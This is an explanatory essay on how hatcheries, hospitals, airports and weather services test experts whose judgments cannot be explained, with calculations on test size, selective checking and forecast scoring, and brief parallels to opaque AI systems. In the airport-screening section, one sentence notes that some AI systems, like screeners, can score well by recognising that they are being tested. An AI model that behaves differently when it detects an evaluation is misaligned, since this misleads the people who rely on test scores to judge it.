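# How institutions learned to trust experts who cannot explain their judgments, and what carries over to AI

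## Experts who judge well but cannot say how

Some experts make good judgments without being able to state the rule behind them. These are called tacit judgments. A chick sexer looks at the rear end of a day-old chick for a few seconds and puts it with the females. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a chest film and asks for more tests. A weather forecaster reads the same charts as a colleague and gives a 70% chance of rain where the colleague would have said 50%. When asked why, such experts can often say little more than that the chick looked female or the shadow seemed wrong.

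Institutions that depend on tacit judgment have to act on it without being able to check the expert's reasoning. A hatchery has to decide which chicks to feed, a hospital whether to do a biopsy, and a weather service what forecast to publish. Over the last century, hatcheries, weather services, wine competitions and radiology departments found other ways to decide which experts to trust. They tested experts on cases whose answers the examiner already knew, scored forecasters' stated probabilities, gave experts the same case twice without telling them, and asked a second expert. People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, and some of these checks may carry over.

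### Michael Polanyi on tacit knowledge

The best-known account of such judgment comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born British scientist who turned to philosophy in middle age. He qualified as a doctor before making a career in physical chemistry, and Gelwick's *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine* traces much of Polanyi's philosophy to that medical training. Polanyi also gained experience reading chest X-rays as a medical officer in the First World War, according to Lysen's *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023).

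Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses a medical student learning to read X-rays as one of its main examples, in a passage that Chalmers's *What is this thing called Science?* (2013) reprints. In a darkened room, the student watches shadows on a fluorescent screen while a radiologist comments on them to assistants in technical language. At first the student can make out the heart, the ribs and a few blotches between them, but nothing that the radiologist is talking about. To the student, the experts "seem to be romancing about figments of their imagination". After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, the student starts to forget the ribs and see the lungs, and eventually scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease.

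The radiologist in this story comments throughout, presumably correctly, but the student can follow the commentary only after learning to see what it refers to. A hospital manager who hopes to judge radiologists by their explanations has the same problem as the student on the first day.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why people can recognise what they cannot fully describe by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face (focal awareness) and relies on the eyes, the mouth and many other details without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). Attending to the details spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. This is why people can recognise an acquaintance at a glance but give a description that would fit millions of others. Witnesses working with the British police of the time put together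 a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, but the result was only one clue among several.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used cycling as an example of a skill whose rule is known. A rider who tips to one side by an angle *α* must steer towards that side along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed, so the curve is gentler at higher speed or with a smaller tilt. Nobody learns to balance by memorizing this formula, and a person can know it and still be unable to ride. A cyclist may even have an "entirely wrong" idea of how cycling works and ride perfectly well.

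Polanyi drew experimental evidence from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who around 1950 briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify them. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. Because the experimenters knew which syllables came with a shock, they did not need the subjects' own accounts to establish that the subjects had learned something.

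Polanyi concluded from such cases that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. An institution assessing an expert needs only his more modest claim, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), that "we can know more than we can tell".

An expert who cannot state a rule may still be following one. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that such judgments seem to be made at a single glance but rest on separate cues that the expert no longer notices. His best evidence comes from reading. In experiments where people had to say whether a word on a screen named a flower, they often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds, although most readers believe that they recognise whole words at sight. Chick sexing also has cues, which instructors point out when they show trainees the rare and confusing configurations. Polanyi's answer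 to this sort of argument was that a teacher can point, but the pupil still has to discover by effort something the teacher could not put into words. The two partly agree, since Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and Horsey accepts that experts cannot identify the cues by introspection.

The dispute matters little to an employer, because nobody can check a verdict against a rule that can't be written down. The lack of a written rule can also make training harder. When Britain faced the threat of invasion in 1940, it had far too few expert aircraft spotters, and most of those it had were enthusiasts. Horsey reports that they had no idea how they had acquired the skill or how to pass it on, and the new training centres had to find their methods partly by trial and error.

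### What institutions go by when they cannot check results

Gelwick retells a story that Polanyi told a student conference in Strasbourg in 1960. A distinguished psychiatrist showed students a patient with a rare type of fit. The students later argued over whether it was epileptic or "hystero-epileptic", an old term for a seizure of psychological origin. The psychiatrist told them it was a true epileptic seizure, but that he could not tell them how to recognise one and they would have to learn by continued experience. Polanyi meant this as a lesson about how doctors learn, but in the meantime the students had to accept the diagnosis because of the psychiatrist's standing.

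Institutions that cannot check results mostly rely on diplomas, seniority, reputation and fluent explanations. A diploma records that someone completed a course and passed its examinations, which may have tested textbook knowledge rather than judgment of new cases. Years of experience teach little to someone who never finds out which of their judgments were wrong. Reputation pools the opinions of colleagues and customers, most of whom could not check the judgments either. Someone can also explain a skill fluently and be wrong, as Polanyi's cyclist could be about how he rides. All four may well correlate with skill, and medical schools have good reasons to require long practice before a doctor gets a licence. But an institution can find out how closely they correlate only by comparing judgments with results, and that comparison is then better evidence of skill than the diploma.

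Experienced birdwatchers can identify a bird from a glimpse by its general look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey writes that these identifications are reliable, but birdwatchers sensibly still want some objective verification. He gives the example of a very common wading bird that had lost its tail. Nobody recognised its jizz from a distance, and a large crowd gathered as word spread. The birdwatchers could identify it only once it landed close to the hide.

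### Four occupations and their true answers

A judgment's true answer is the fact someone can check it against. Occupations differ greatly in how soon people learn the true answer, and in whether they learn it at all.

Chick sexers sort day-old chicks by sex for egg producers, who do not want to feed males. A professional sexer quoted by Horsey says they sort 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour. One of that sexer's colleagues said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Someone can check the sexer's judgment immediately by dissecting the chick, or wait five or six weeks until adult feathers start to appear.

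Weather forecasters estimate, among other things, the chance of rain tomorrow. They work to a deadline, usually with a few hours and the output of computer models. A rain gauge shows a day later whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, so a forecaster who issues one forecast a day learns the outcomes of several hundred forecasts a year.

Radiologists examine medical images for signs of disease, and in mass screening they may spend only a minute or two on each patient. If they report something suspicious, a biopsy can show within days or weeks whether they were right, but if they report nothing, nobody takes a biopsy, and a missed tumour may be discovered years later or never. Radiologists therefore learn about false alarms much sooner than about misses. This is an example of selective checking, in which people learn the true answer only for cases that received one of the possible verdicts.

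Wine judges at a competition taste dozens of wines in a day, spend a few minutes at most on each, and award scores or medals. A taster who names the grape and the vintage can check the label, but there is no agreed true answer to whether the wine deserves a gold medal, and nothing that happens later will provide one.

That last difference matters more than any difference in speed. Slow or partial true answers make checking difficult, because the hatchery must kill chicks or wait for feathers, and the hospital must follow its patients for years. A wine competition can never get a true answer. Its organisers might choose a stand-in, such as the wine's later sale price, but they would then be testing how well judges predict prices. Without a stand-in, they can check only whether a judge gives the same wine the same score twice and whether the judges agree with one another.

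### Accuracy, calibration, repeatability and agreement

People often confuse four measures of expert judgment. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the true answer. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Repeatability is how closely one judge's verdicts match when the judge sees the same case again. Agreement is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same case match.

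An invented example shows the differences. Three radiologists read the same ten chest films. The examiner knows from biopsies which patients have a tumour, so this is a known-answer test. A month later the radiologists read the films again without being told they have seen them before, so each film is also a blind repeat. Readers A and B trained under the same teacher and picked up the same bad habits. They give identical verdicts on every film in both sessions and are wrong about the same four each time. Both say they are 90% sure of each verdict. Reader C is wrong about two films in the first session and two different films in the second, all of which A and B got right. Reader C claims to be 80% sure each time.

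| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, each session | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Calibration | says 90%, right 60% of the time | says 90%, right 60% of the time | says 80%, right 80% of the time |
| Repeatability | same verdict on 10 of 10 | same verdict on 10 of 10 | same verdict on 6 of 10 |
| Agreement | 10 of 10 with B, 4 of 10 with C | 10 of 10 with A, 4 of 10 with C | 4 of 10 with A, 4 of 10 with B |

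Reader C is the best of the three, but a department without the biopsies would probably dismiss C. It would see two consistent readers who always agree with each other, and a third who contradicts them both and is inconsistent from month to month.

Inconsistency limits accuracy. When a reader gives two different verdicts on the same film, at least one must be wrong. If the verdicts differ on a share *d* of the films, the error rate averaged over the two sessions is at least *d*/2, and the average accuracy is at most 1 − *d*/2. Reader C changed the verdict on 40% of the films, so their average accuracy was at most 80%. The same arithmetic applies to two readers who disagree with each other. Lysen recounts that American studies of the late 1940s found that X-ray readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. Consistency does not guarantee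 accuracy, however, because two readers can agree with each other and with their own earlier readings and still be wrong about every film.

The word "reliability" is ambiguous here because three disciplines use it differently. Meteorologists mean calibration. Psychologists mean the consistency of a measurement, which covers repeatability and agreement, and they recognize that a test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Many philosophers call a way of forming beliefs reliable if it mostly produces true ones, which is close to accuracy. A psychologist would call Readers A and B highly reliable. A meteorologist would not, and a philosopher would hesitate because they were right only six times out of ten.

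### Why the question arises for AI

A modern AI system learns the rules it uses to answer questions from a very large number of training examples; developers do not write them. The rules are spread over so many numerical settings that nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program. Researchers have ways of looking inside, but so far these give a partial picture. An opaque system is an AI system whose outputs people can observe but whose reasons they cannot reliably determine. Where true answers exist, people can score its outputs just as they would score a chick sexer's. But unlike the chick sexer, the system will nearly always give well-written reasons when asked, which makes matters harder because the user cannot tell from the prose whether those reasons describe the process that led to the answer. A hospital that wants to act on such an answer must decide, as the hatchery did,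 whether to trust a judgment that cannot be reliably explained, and it cannot rely on the system's years of service.

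## Testing experts on cases whose answer is known

Chick sexing suits known-answer tests unusually well because dissection shows each bird's sex and hatcheries have thousands of chicks. Poultry keepers started testing sexers almost as soon as the occupation existed.

### How vent sexing spread

Vent sexers tell male chicks from female ones by looking inside the vent, the opening below the tail. Nishio (2019) traces the method to 1924, when Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono, researchers at an experiment station in Chiba, Japan, found that male chicks have a slight bump there. The Densho Encyclopedia's *Chick sexing* gives 1925 and credits veterinary scientists at Tokyo University. A poultry farmer named Manabu Kojima went to the Chiba station to learn the technique, but at home he found that many females had questionable bumps too. He examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to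 the different shapes and colours, which led the researchers to refine the method.

Chick sexers formed their first association in 1929 and began to hold competitions. Early competitors took 13 minutes to sex 100 chicks and sometimes made mistakes. A professional today may need little more than three minutes. By 1934 the Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School, which ran two-year courses, had trained more than 1,400 sexers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017).

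Poultry keepers outside Japan found the skill hard to believe. In *Chick Sexing*, Beeson (1934) told Canadian readers that nearly every mail brought a letter asking whether the method needed "an extra sense" that only a few Japanese had. The Japanese expert Hikosaburo Yogo (Nishio spells the name Yogi) answered such doubts with demonstrations. At a convention of the International Baby Chick Association in Grand Rapids, Michigan, he sexed 100 chicks in six and a half minutes. According to the newspaper report *Easy to Discover Baby Chicks' Sex*, the sceptics then cut the chicks open and found no errors.

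The demonstration ruled out guessing, but it could not measure Yogo's accuracy precisely. A sexer who is right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 chicks in a row right, and one who is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance. The audience could therefore be fairly confident that Yogo's accuracy was above 97%, but could not tell 99% from 99.9%. They also learned little about other sexers, since the association was sending one person overseas to impress customers and presumably chose one of its best.

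The first American chick-sexing schools seem more likely to have opened in 1934 than in 1937. Biederman and Shiffrar's *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) dates schools in Washington state and in Petaluma, California, to 1934, while the Densho Encyclopedia names a school that Shigeru John Nitta founded in 1937 as the first. The earlier date fits the career of Heimer Carlson, a sexer interviewed for the 1987 paper, who was in the first Petaluma class and had worked for 50 years by 1984. A school in New Westminster, British Columbia, was certainly teaching by March 1934.

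Most hatcheries could not judge a sexer before hiring one, so they relied on associations to do it. In 1938 the British Minister of Labour told Parliament that 18 Japanese sexers were working in the country for £1 a week plus board and lodging (Hansard, 1938). Employers also paid the Japanese Chick-Sexing Association a substantial fee for each man. An association's reputation is worth the fee only if somebody has tested the sexers.

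### Certificate examinations

New Zealand's Department of Agriculture held its first chick-sexing examination in November 1935. Fifteen students sat it and three passed, two with the minimum accuracy of 90% and one with 91%. Another student, E. J. Wilkins, scored 96%, but the examiners disqualified her because three of her chicks died. The newspaper columnist Utility-Fancy, in *Poultry Notes*, called her performance amazing. The rule was sensible, though, because a hatchery wants live pullets (young hens), and a sexer who kills chicks while sorting them costs it money, however accurate the sorting.

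By 1940 the department required 95% for a first-class certificate. Peat, in *Poultry Notes*, reported that Alan Pirie had earned a second-class one with 91%, after scoring between 90% and 98% while being coached. The standard was similar in 1948, when H. C. Paterson, a former serviceman, gained a certificate by sexing 200 chicks in 40 minutes with 95% accuracy. That was the minimum, according to the Bay of Plenty Beacon's *First Rehab. Trained Chick Sexer Completes Very Exacting Course* (1948), and more than three candidates rarely passed in a year. Few candidates passed elsewhere either. Only one of ten passed an examination in Sydney, and none of the British poultry keepers who took the National Poultry Council's test in 1936 did.

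Teachers reported better results. One instructor told Canadian Poultry Magazine that after a four-day class in Ontario, six of fifteen hatcherymen were sexing chicks with 90 to 95% accuracy and the rest with at least 80%. In New Zealand, students usually needed at least two full seasons of intensive training before they were ready to apply for a certificate. The Ontario students may have worked slowly or on few birds, and their own teacher counted their errors.

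The number of birds in a test matters a great deal, because one student's scores can vary widely between small tests. At the New Westminster school in 1934, students took three tests of 25 chicks each on the last day of a two-week course. Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934) printed the marks: one student scored 80, 76 and 84%, another 92, 72 and 80%, and a third 80, 88 and 80%. The magazine called the third student the steadiest.

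Chance alone could produce all of these differences. If a sexer's true accuracy is *a*, and each chick is an independent trial, the standard deviation of the score on *n* chicks is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With *a* = 80% and *n* = 25, that is 8 percentage points, so a student whose skill never changed would often score as low as 72% or as high as 88%. The magazine's steadiest student had varied by 8 points, as much as the first student.

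A test of 200 chicks is much better, though still less exact than a certificate suggests. The probability that a sexer makes exactly *k* errors on *n* chicks is C(*n*, *k*)(1 − *a*)^*k* *a*^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* chicks to get wrong. A candidate who needs 95% on 200 chicks may make up to ten errors. Adding up the probabilities from zero errors to ten gives the chance of passing:

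| True accuracy | Chance of passing (at most 10 errors in 200) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 93% | 17% |
| 95% | 58% |
| 98% | 99.7% |

An examination like this keeps out nearly everyone whose accuracy is 90% or less. But a candidate exactly at the required standard fails about four times in ten, and one slightly below it has a fair chance of passing on a second or third attempt. A bare pass also doesn't show whether the sexer's accuracy is 95% or 98%. Over a million chicks, roughly a year's work for a professional, a hatchery would get 50,000 errors at 95% and 20,000 at 98%.

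Doubling the test from 200 chicks to 400 would distinguish the two sexers much more reliably. On 400 chicks, a sexer who is 95% accurate would make 20 errors on average, and one who is 98% accurate would make eight. If the examiner passed everyone with 13 errors or fewer, the 95% sexer would pass about 6% of the time and the 98% sexer would fail about 3% of the time. With 200 chicks and a limit of six errors, each mistake would happen more than 10% of the time.

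These sums treat all chicks as equally difficult, but some are harder to sex than others. The poultry scientist T. H. Canfield, who classified 10,000 chicks around 1940, found that two of the rare male types together made up only 0.58% of the males. More than half of 200-chick examinations with 100 males would include no chick of either type, so a sexer who always got these types wrong would usually lose no marks.

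Examination conditions also differed from working conditions. Paterson's 200 chicks in 40 minutes is a rate of 300 an hour, but a common working speed was 500. The Bay of Plenty Beacon added that sexers who fell below 95% usually did so towards the end of the season, when the strain began to affect their work, an effect that a 40-minute test could not have measured.

### Pay and daily checks in the hatchery

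Employers could check a sexer's accuracy on more birds than any examiner could, because they had all season. The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to reach their best, which they recalled as 99.4% accuracy at 960 birds an hour. Such recollections deserve some suspicion, but Biederman and Shiffrar found these credible because hatcheries kept careful records and paid sexers by the number of birds they got right.

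When a sexer was unsure about a chick, other sexers looked at it. If they disagreed, someone cut the bird open and examined its sex organs. This settled the question and gave the sexers immediate feedback on the birds they found hardest.

One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each bird they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each error. A sexer with accuracy *a* therefore earned an average of *a* − 35(1 − *a*) cents a bird, and broke even at 35/36, or 97.2%. A sexer with 98% accuracy earned 0.28 cents a bird and one with 99.4% earned 0.78 cents, nearly three times as much for an improvement of 1.4 percentage points. A sexer with 95% accuracy, the New Zealand pass mark, would have owed the hatchery an average of 0.8 cents a bird.

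Such a scheme also determines how fast a sexer should work. Pacific Standard describes a sexer of the 1940s named Ruby Sebree, who could do 1,100 birds an hour with 95% accuracy or 900 an hour without error. Under the later hatchery's terms, she would have lost $8.80 an hour at the faster pace and earned $9.00 an hour at the slower one. Each pure guess would have cost her 17 cents on average, so asking a colleague would have been well worth the time.

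Employers with records like these had less need for certificates. According to *Chick Sexer (Vent Sexer)*, 2005 guidance from the British government's Work Permits (UK), the industry required sexers to reach 98% accuracy and at least 700 chicks an hour after three years of training, but they did not have to register with any professional body.

### Errors that nobody finds

The pay scheme works as intended only if the hatchery finds both kinds of error. A male among the pullets becomes obvious within weeks as he grows. A female among the males usually dies the same day, and nobody learns of the mistake unless someone opens the carcass. This is selective checking, because the hatchery learns the true sex only of the chicks that the sexer called female.

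Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers understood this. One way to deal with an ambiguous chick was to call it male and so "bury" a possible mistake. Suppose that a sexer is certain, and right, about 90 chicks out of 100, half of them male, and cannot tell with the other ten, which are also half male. The sexer can put all ten with the males or all ten with the females:

| Ten doubtful chicks called | Chicks sold as pullets | Cockerels among them | Pullets killed | Accuracy the buyer sees | True accuracy |
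|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| male | 45 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| female | 55 | 5 | 0 | 91% | 95% |

The two sexers are equally accurate, but the buyer will think much better of the one who killed five healthy pullets. If a hatchery paid 1 cent per chick and charged 35 cents per error, but counted errors only among the chicks called female, calling a doubtful chick male would always earn the cent, while calling it female would lose 17 cents on average. Little except the hatchery's suspicion would restrain the sexer when the trays held far more males than females.

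Some sellers in New Zealand guaranteed 95% accuracy, meaning that they would make an allowance if a buyer found more than five cockerels among 100 pullets, according to the Evening Post's *Day-Old Pullets* (1936). The guarantee did not cover females that the sexer had thrown out. The article also said that keen sexers who did not want to destroy pullets might put doubtful chicks with the females, and so appear less accurate than they were.

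A farmer who signed as "H." may have met such a sexer. In a letter to The Press, *Chicken Sexing* (1936), H. described having 170 chicks sexed by a Japanese expert, who called 62 of them male. Those 62 were killed and five others died. A month later, at least 30 of the 103 supposed pullets had turned out to be cockerels. The sexer had therefore been wrong about at least 30 of the 170 chicks and was at most 82% accurate, whereas H. had heard that 95% was usual. The true figure may have been lower, but H. would have had to open the 62 killed chicks to find out. The sexer called only 36% of the batch male, which suggests that the doubtful chicks had gone in with the pullets, although one letter from a disappointed customer is little evidence about sexers in general.

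The remedy is to check some of the cases that nobody would otherwise check. A hatchery can estimate how many errors it has missed by dissecting a random sample of the chicks in the male tray. A formal test in which an examiner checks every chick avoids the problem, which is one advantage over relying on a season's complaints.

### The experiment with 18 pictures

Biederman and Shiffrar also tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published figure of the genitals of male and female chicks, unable to tell what distinguished them. Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks, agreed to circle the critical area in each picture. The area contained the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once the researchers knew where to look, they saw a simple difference in the bead's shape, which was convex in males and flat or concave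 in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that this was the distinction.

They then tested whether the rule could replace experience. Thirty-six students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing judged 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without feedback. About half then spent roughly a minute reading an instruction sheet. It described where to find the bead and explained that males look round, "like a ball or watermelon", and females pointed or flat. Everyone judged the same pictures again in a different order. The researchers also gave the pictures to their five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average.

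| Group | Pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% |
| Uninstructed novices, first and second attempts | 59.0%, then 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% |

After one minute of reading, the novices beat the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 pictures also rose, from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, so the novices were now mostly misjudging the same pictures as the professionals. The rise in correlation, more than the rise in accuracy, suggests that the rule captured something the professionals were using.

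Part of a tacit judgment could thus be put into words. It is less clear how large a part, because the researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they tested it on and did not try it on new ones. The instructed and uninstructed novices also came from different universities. Random assignment would have made the result stronger, but a difference between universities would not easily explain why the instructed group improved by more than 20 points while the other group got slightly worse.

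Words and pictures had helped sexers from the start. Kojima had written his guide in the 1920s, and Beeson was using an illustrated textbook half a century before the experiment, although none of the five professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams in training, and Biederman and Shiffrar knew of no other pictures of the variations. Beeson reached about 80% accuracy after two weeks of intermittent practice and insisted that nobody could learn from the book alone. A learner first had to master opening the vent, which the Japanese called learning "to see with your fingers", and then had to compare the book's photographs with live chicks.

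Horsey argues that such brief instruction could help so much because people can learn cues without being aware of it, but only if they attend to the right features. They do this automatically with faces and familiar animals, but not with chicks' vents, and people kept poultry for millennia without discovering the difference between male and female vents. Training shows learners where to look, and they can then pick up the cues through repeated exposure. On this account, the novices had learned a rule that they still had to apply consciously, while Carlson needed about half a second per bird. Philosophers who use the chick sexer as an example of knowledge without reasons tend to leave out that an instructor shows the learner where to look.

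The professionals scored only 72%, though they reported accuracies above 99% at work. Canfield had made the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types. Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was, which raised the professionals' score to 84% and accounted for about half of the gap, and they guessed that the rest came from using photographs. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead expand and contract. A photograph also fixes the angle and the light. In one picture of a female, the bead looked convex, so all five professionals called her male.

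A hatchery that hired on the basis of this test would have chosen the instructed novices over the professionals, because the novices scored higher even after weighting, by 90% to 84%. Yet, as Biederman and Shiffrar acknowledged, the novices could hardly have matched professionals on the job, because they had never learned to handle a chick. The test left out that part of the skill, although its answer key was correct and its marking was fair.

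### Readers who know they are being tested

Selective checking is also a problem in radiology, where the stakes are higher. Since 1991, radiologists and others who read mammograms (breast X-rays) for Britain's screening programme have been able to test themselves with a scheme called PERFORMS. Readers judge sets of difficult cases whose outcomes the organisers know, then compare their results with their colleagues'. The scheme avoids selective checking because a reader who misses a tumour in a test set finds out straight away.

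The organisers of a test set have to include a much higher proportion of cancers than readers see at work. Fewer than one in a hundred women who attend screening have breast cancer, so a set of 60 ordinary cases would often contain none. Readers know that the test set is different, and that their mistakes won't harm a patient or bring one back for needless tests.

In 2008, David Gur and colleagues compared how well radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there. A hospital that relied on the laboratory scores would have underestimated its radiologists and overestimated the differences between them.

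Tests may also considerably overstate how well experts spot a disease in ordinary work if the disease is much more common in the test. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

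The two results do not contradict each other. Gur's group compared overall performance, which includes both false alarms and misses, whereas the 30% and 12% are misses only. A reader who expects many cancers may call back more women, and so find more tumours and raise more false alarms. So without some comparison of the two settings, we cannot tell from a test-set score whether a reader will do better or worse in the clinic.

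Airports have tried to remove the difference between test and job conditions by testing security screeners while they work. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. With threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message appears saying that the item was fictional, and if not, the system records a miss. Supervisors learn about misses, which they would seldom discover with real bags, and they measure screeners at normal speed, amid the usual noise and boredom. The fake threats also make targets less rare, which may itself keep screeners more alert.

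The method works only if screeners cannot tell a fake threat from a real one before they respond. If the image library is small, they come to recognise the pictures, and a badly inserted image can look wrong in a way that a real gun would not. Screeners may then score well by recognising the test, which some AI systems can also do. The calculation for chick sexers also applies here. A screener who catches 90% of fake threats and sees 50 of them in a month will have a monthly score with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a difference between two screeners' scores in a single month may be due to chance.

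## Scoring weather forecasters on the probabilities they state

Hatcheries could rate chick sexers by accuracy because about half of all chicks are male. When one of two possible answers is rare, a useless judge can look like an expert if rated by accuracy. Meteorologists learned this in 1884 from a set of tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

J. P. Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which ran the national weather service at the time. From March to May 1884 he forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

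| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published his figures, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored higher by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That forecast would have been right in 2,752 of the 2,803 cases, or 98.2%.

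Finley did know something about tornadoes, however. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, since he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory.

Within months, his critics proposed scores that gave him credit for this knowledge. Gilbert divided the 28 hits by the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. He then refined this ratio by subtracting the hits Finley could have expected by luck. If Finley had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8, would have been right. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28/51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm (72/2,752).

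| Score | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's ratio | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for luck | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's difference | 0.523 | 0 |

Someone who never forecasts a tornado is the better expert by the first score but worthless by the other three. A weather service therefore has to choose a score before it can identify its best forecaster, and that choice can determine who looks expert. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who proposed further scores, wrote that Finley's percentage was a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

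None of the scores in the table reflects how much harm an error does. A missed tornado may kill people, while a false alarm may send them to the cellar for an afternoon. As Murphy recounts, a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too small to justify an ordinary weather forecast might well justify a tornado warning. A forecaster who can say only yes or no has to weigh missed tornadoes against false alarms on everyone's behalf, whereas one who states a probability lets people weigh them for themselves.

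### From words to percentages

Forecasters had long suggested probabilities with words such as "likely", but they did not all mean the same thing by them. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, Stallard observed that some forecasters used "chance" to mean a probability of 50%, while others used it to mean one below 20%.

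Meteorologists used to credit W. E. Cooke, who published a paper on weighting forecasts in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts. Murphy reported in *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998) that parts of Cooke's argument were older. Cleve Hallenbeck may have been the first to give percentages for a clearly defined event, in 1920, according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (2014). The Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued such forecasts for the Pecos Valley that year.

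Probability forecasts of rain spread slowly. A private company, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, according to Winkler and Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975). Government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. The Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, extended the practice nationwide in 1965.

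Officially, a 30% forecast meant a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch of rain, or the equivalent in snow, would fall at a given point during a stated period, usually 12 hours. This definition left little room for argument about the outcome, which someone checked on the official rain gauge.

Murphy and Winkler (1973) report in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that both forecasters and the public resisted probability forecasts at first. In 1966, the meteorologist Edward Epstein thought that his own profession's doubts had held the idea back even more than the public's. Some of the discomfort arose because probabilities made forecasters' limits visible. When members of the Weather Bureau tried them around 1950, some were disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence. Stallard suggests that fear of criticism also contributed,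 since forecasters often gave a flat "rain" or "no rain" to avoid it, even when they could not tell which it would be. By the mid-1970s, however, Winkler and Murphy thought that most forecasters and members of the public had come to value the percentages.

### The Brier score

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so a weather service cannot simply count errors. Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau proposed a solution in a three-page paper. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, coded each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaged the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster states probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the outcomes are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the Brier score is

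(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the average if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are always certain and always wrong score 1. Brier's own figures are twice as large because he also added the squared gap for "no rain". Researchers now use the same score for machine-learned weather models and for the confidence that language models state.

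Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 20% every day, a figure anyone could get from an almanac. Forecaster B says 80% on 20 days, and it rains on 16 of them. B says 5% on the other 80 days, and it rains on four of them. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's score is (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²)/100 = 0.16. B's is (16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.95² + 76 × 0.05²)/100 = 0.07.

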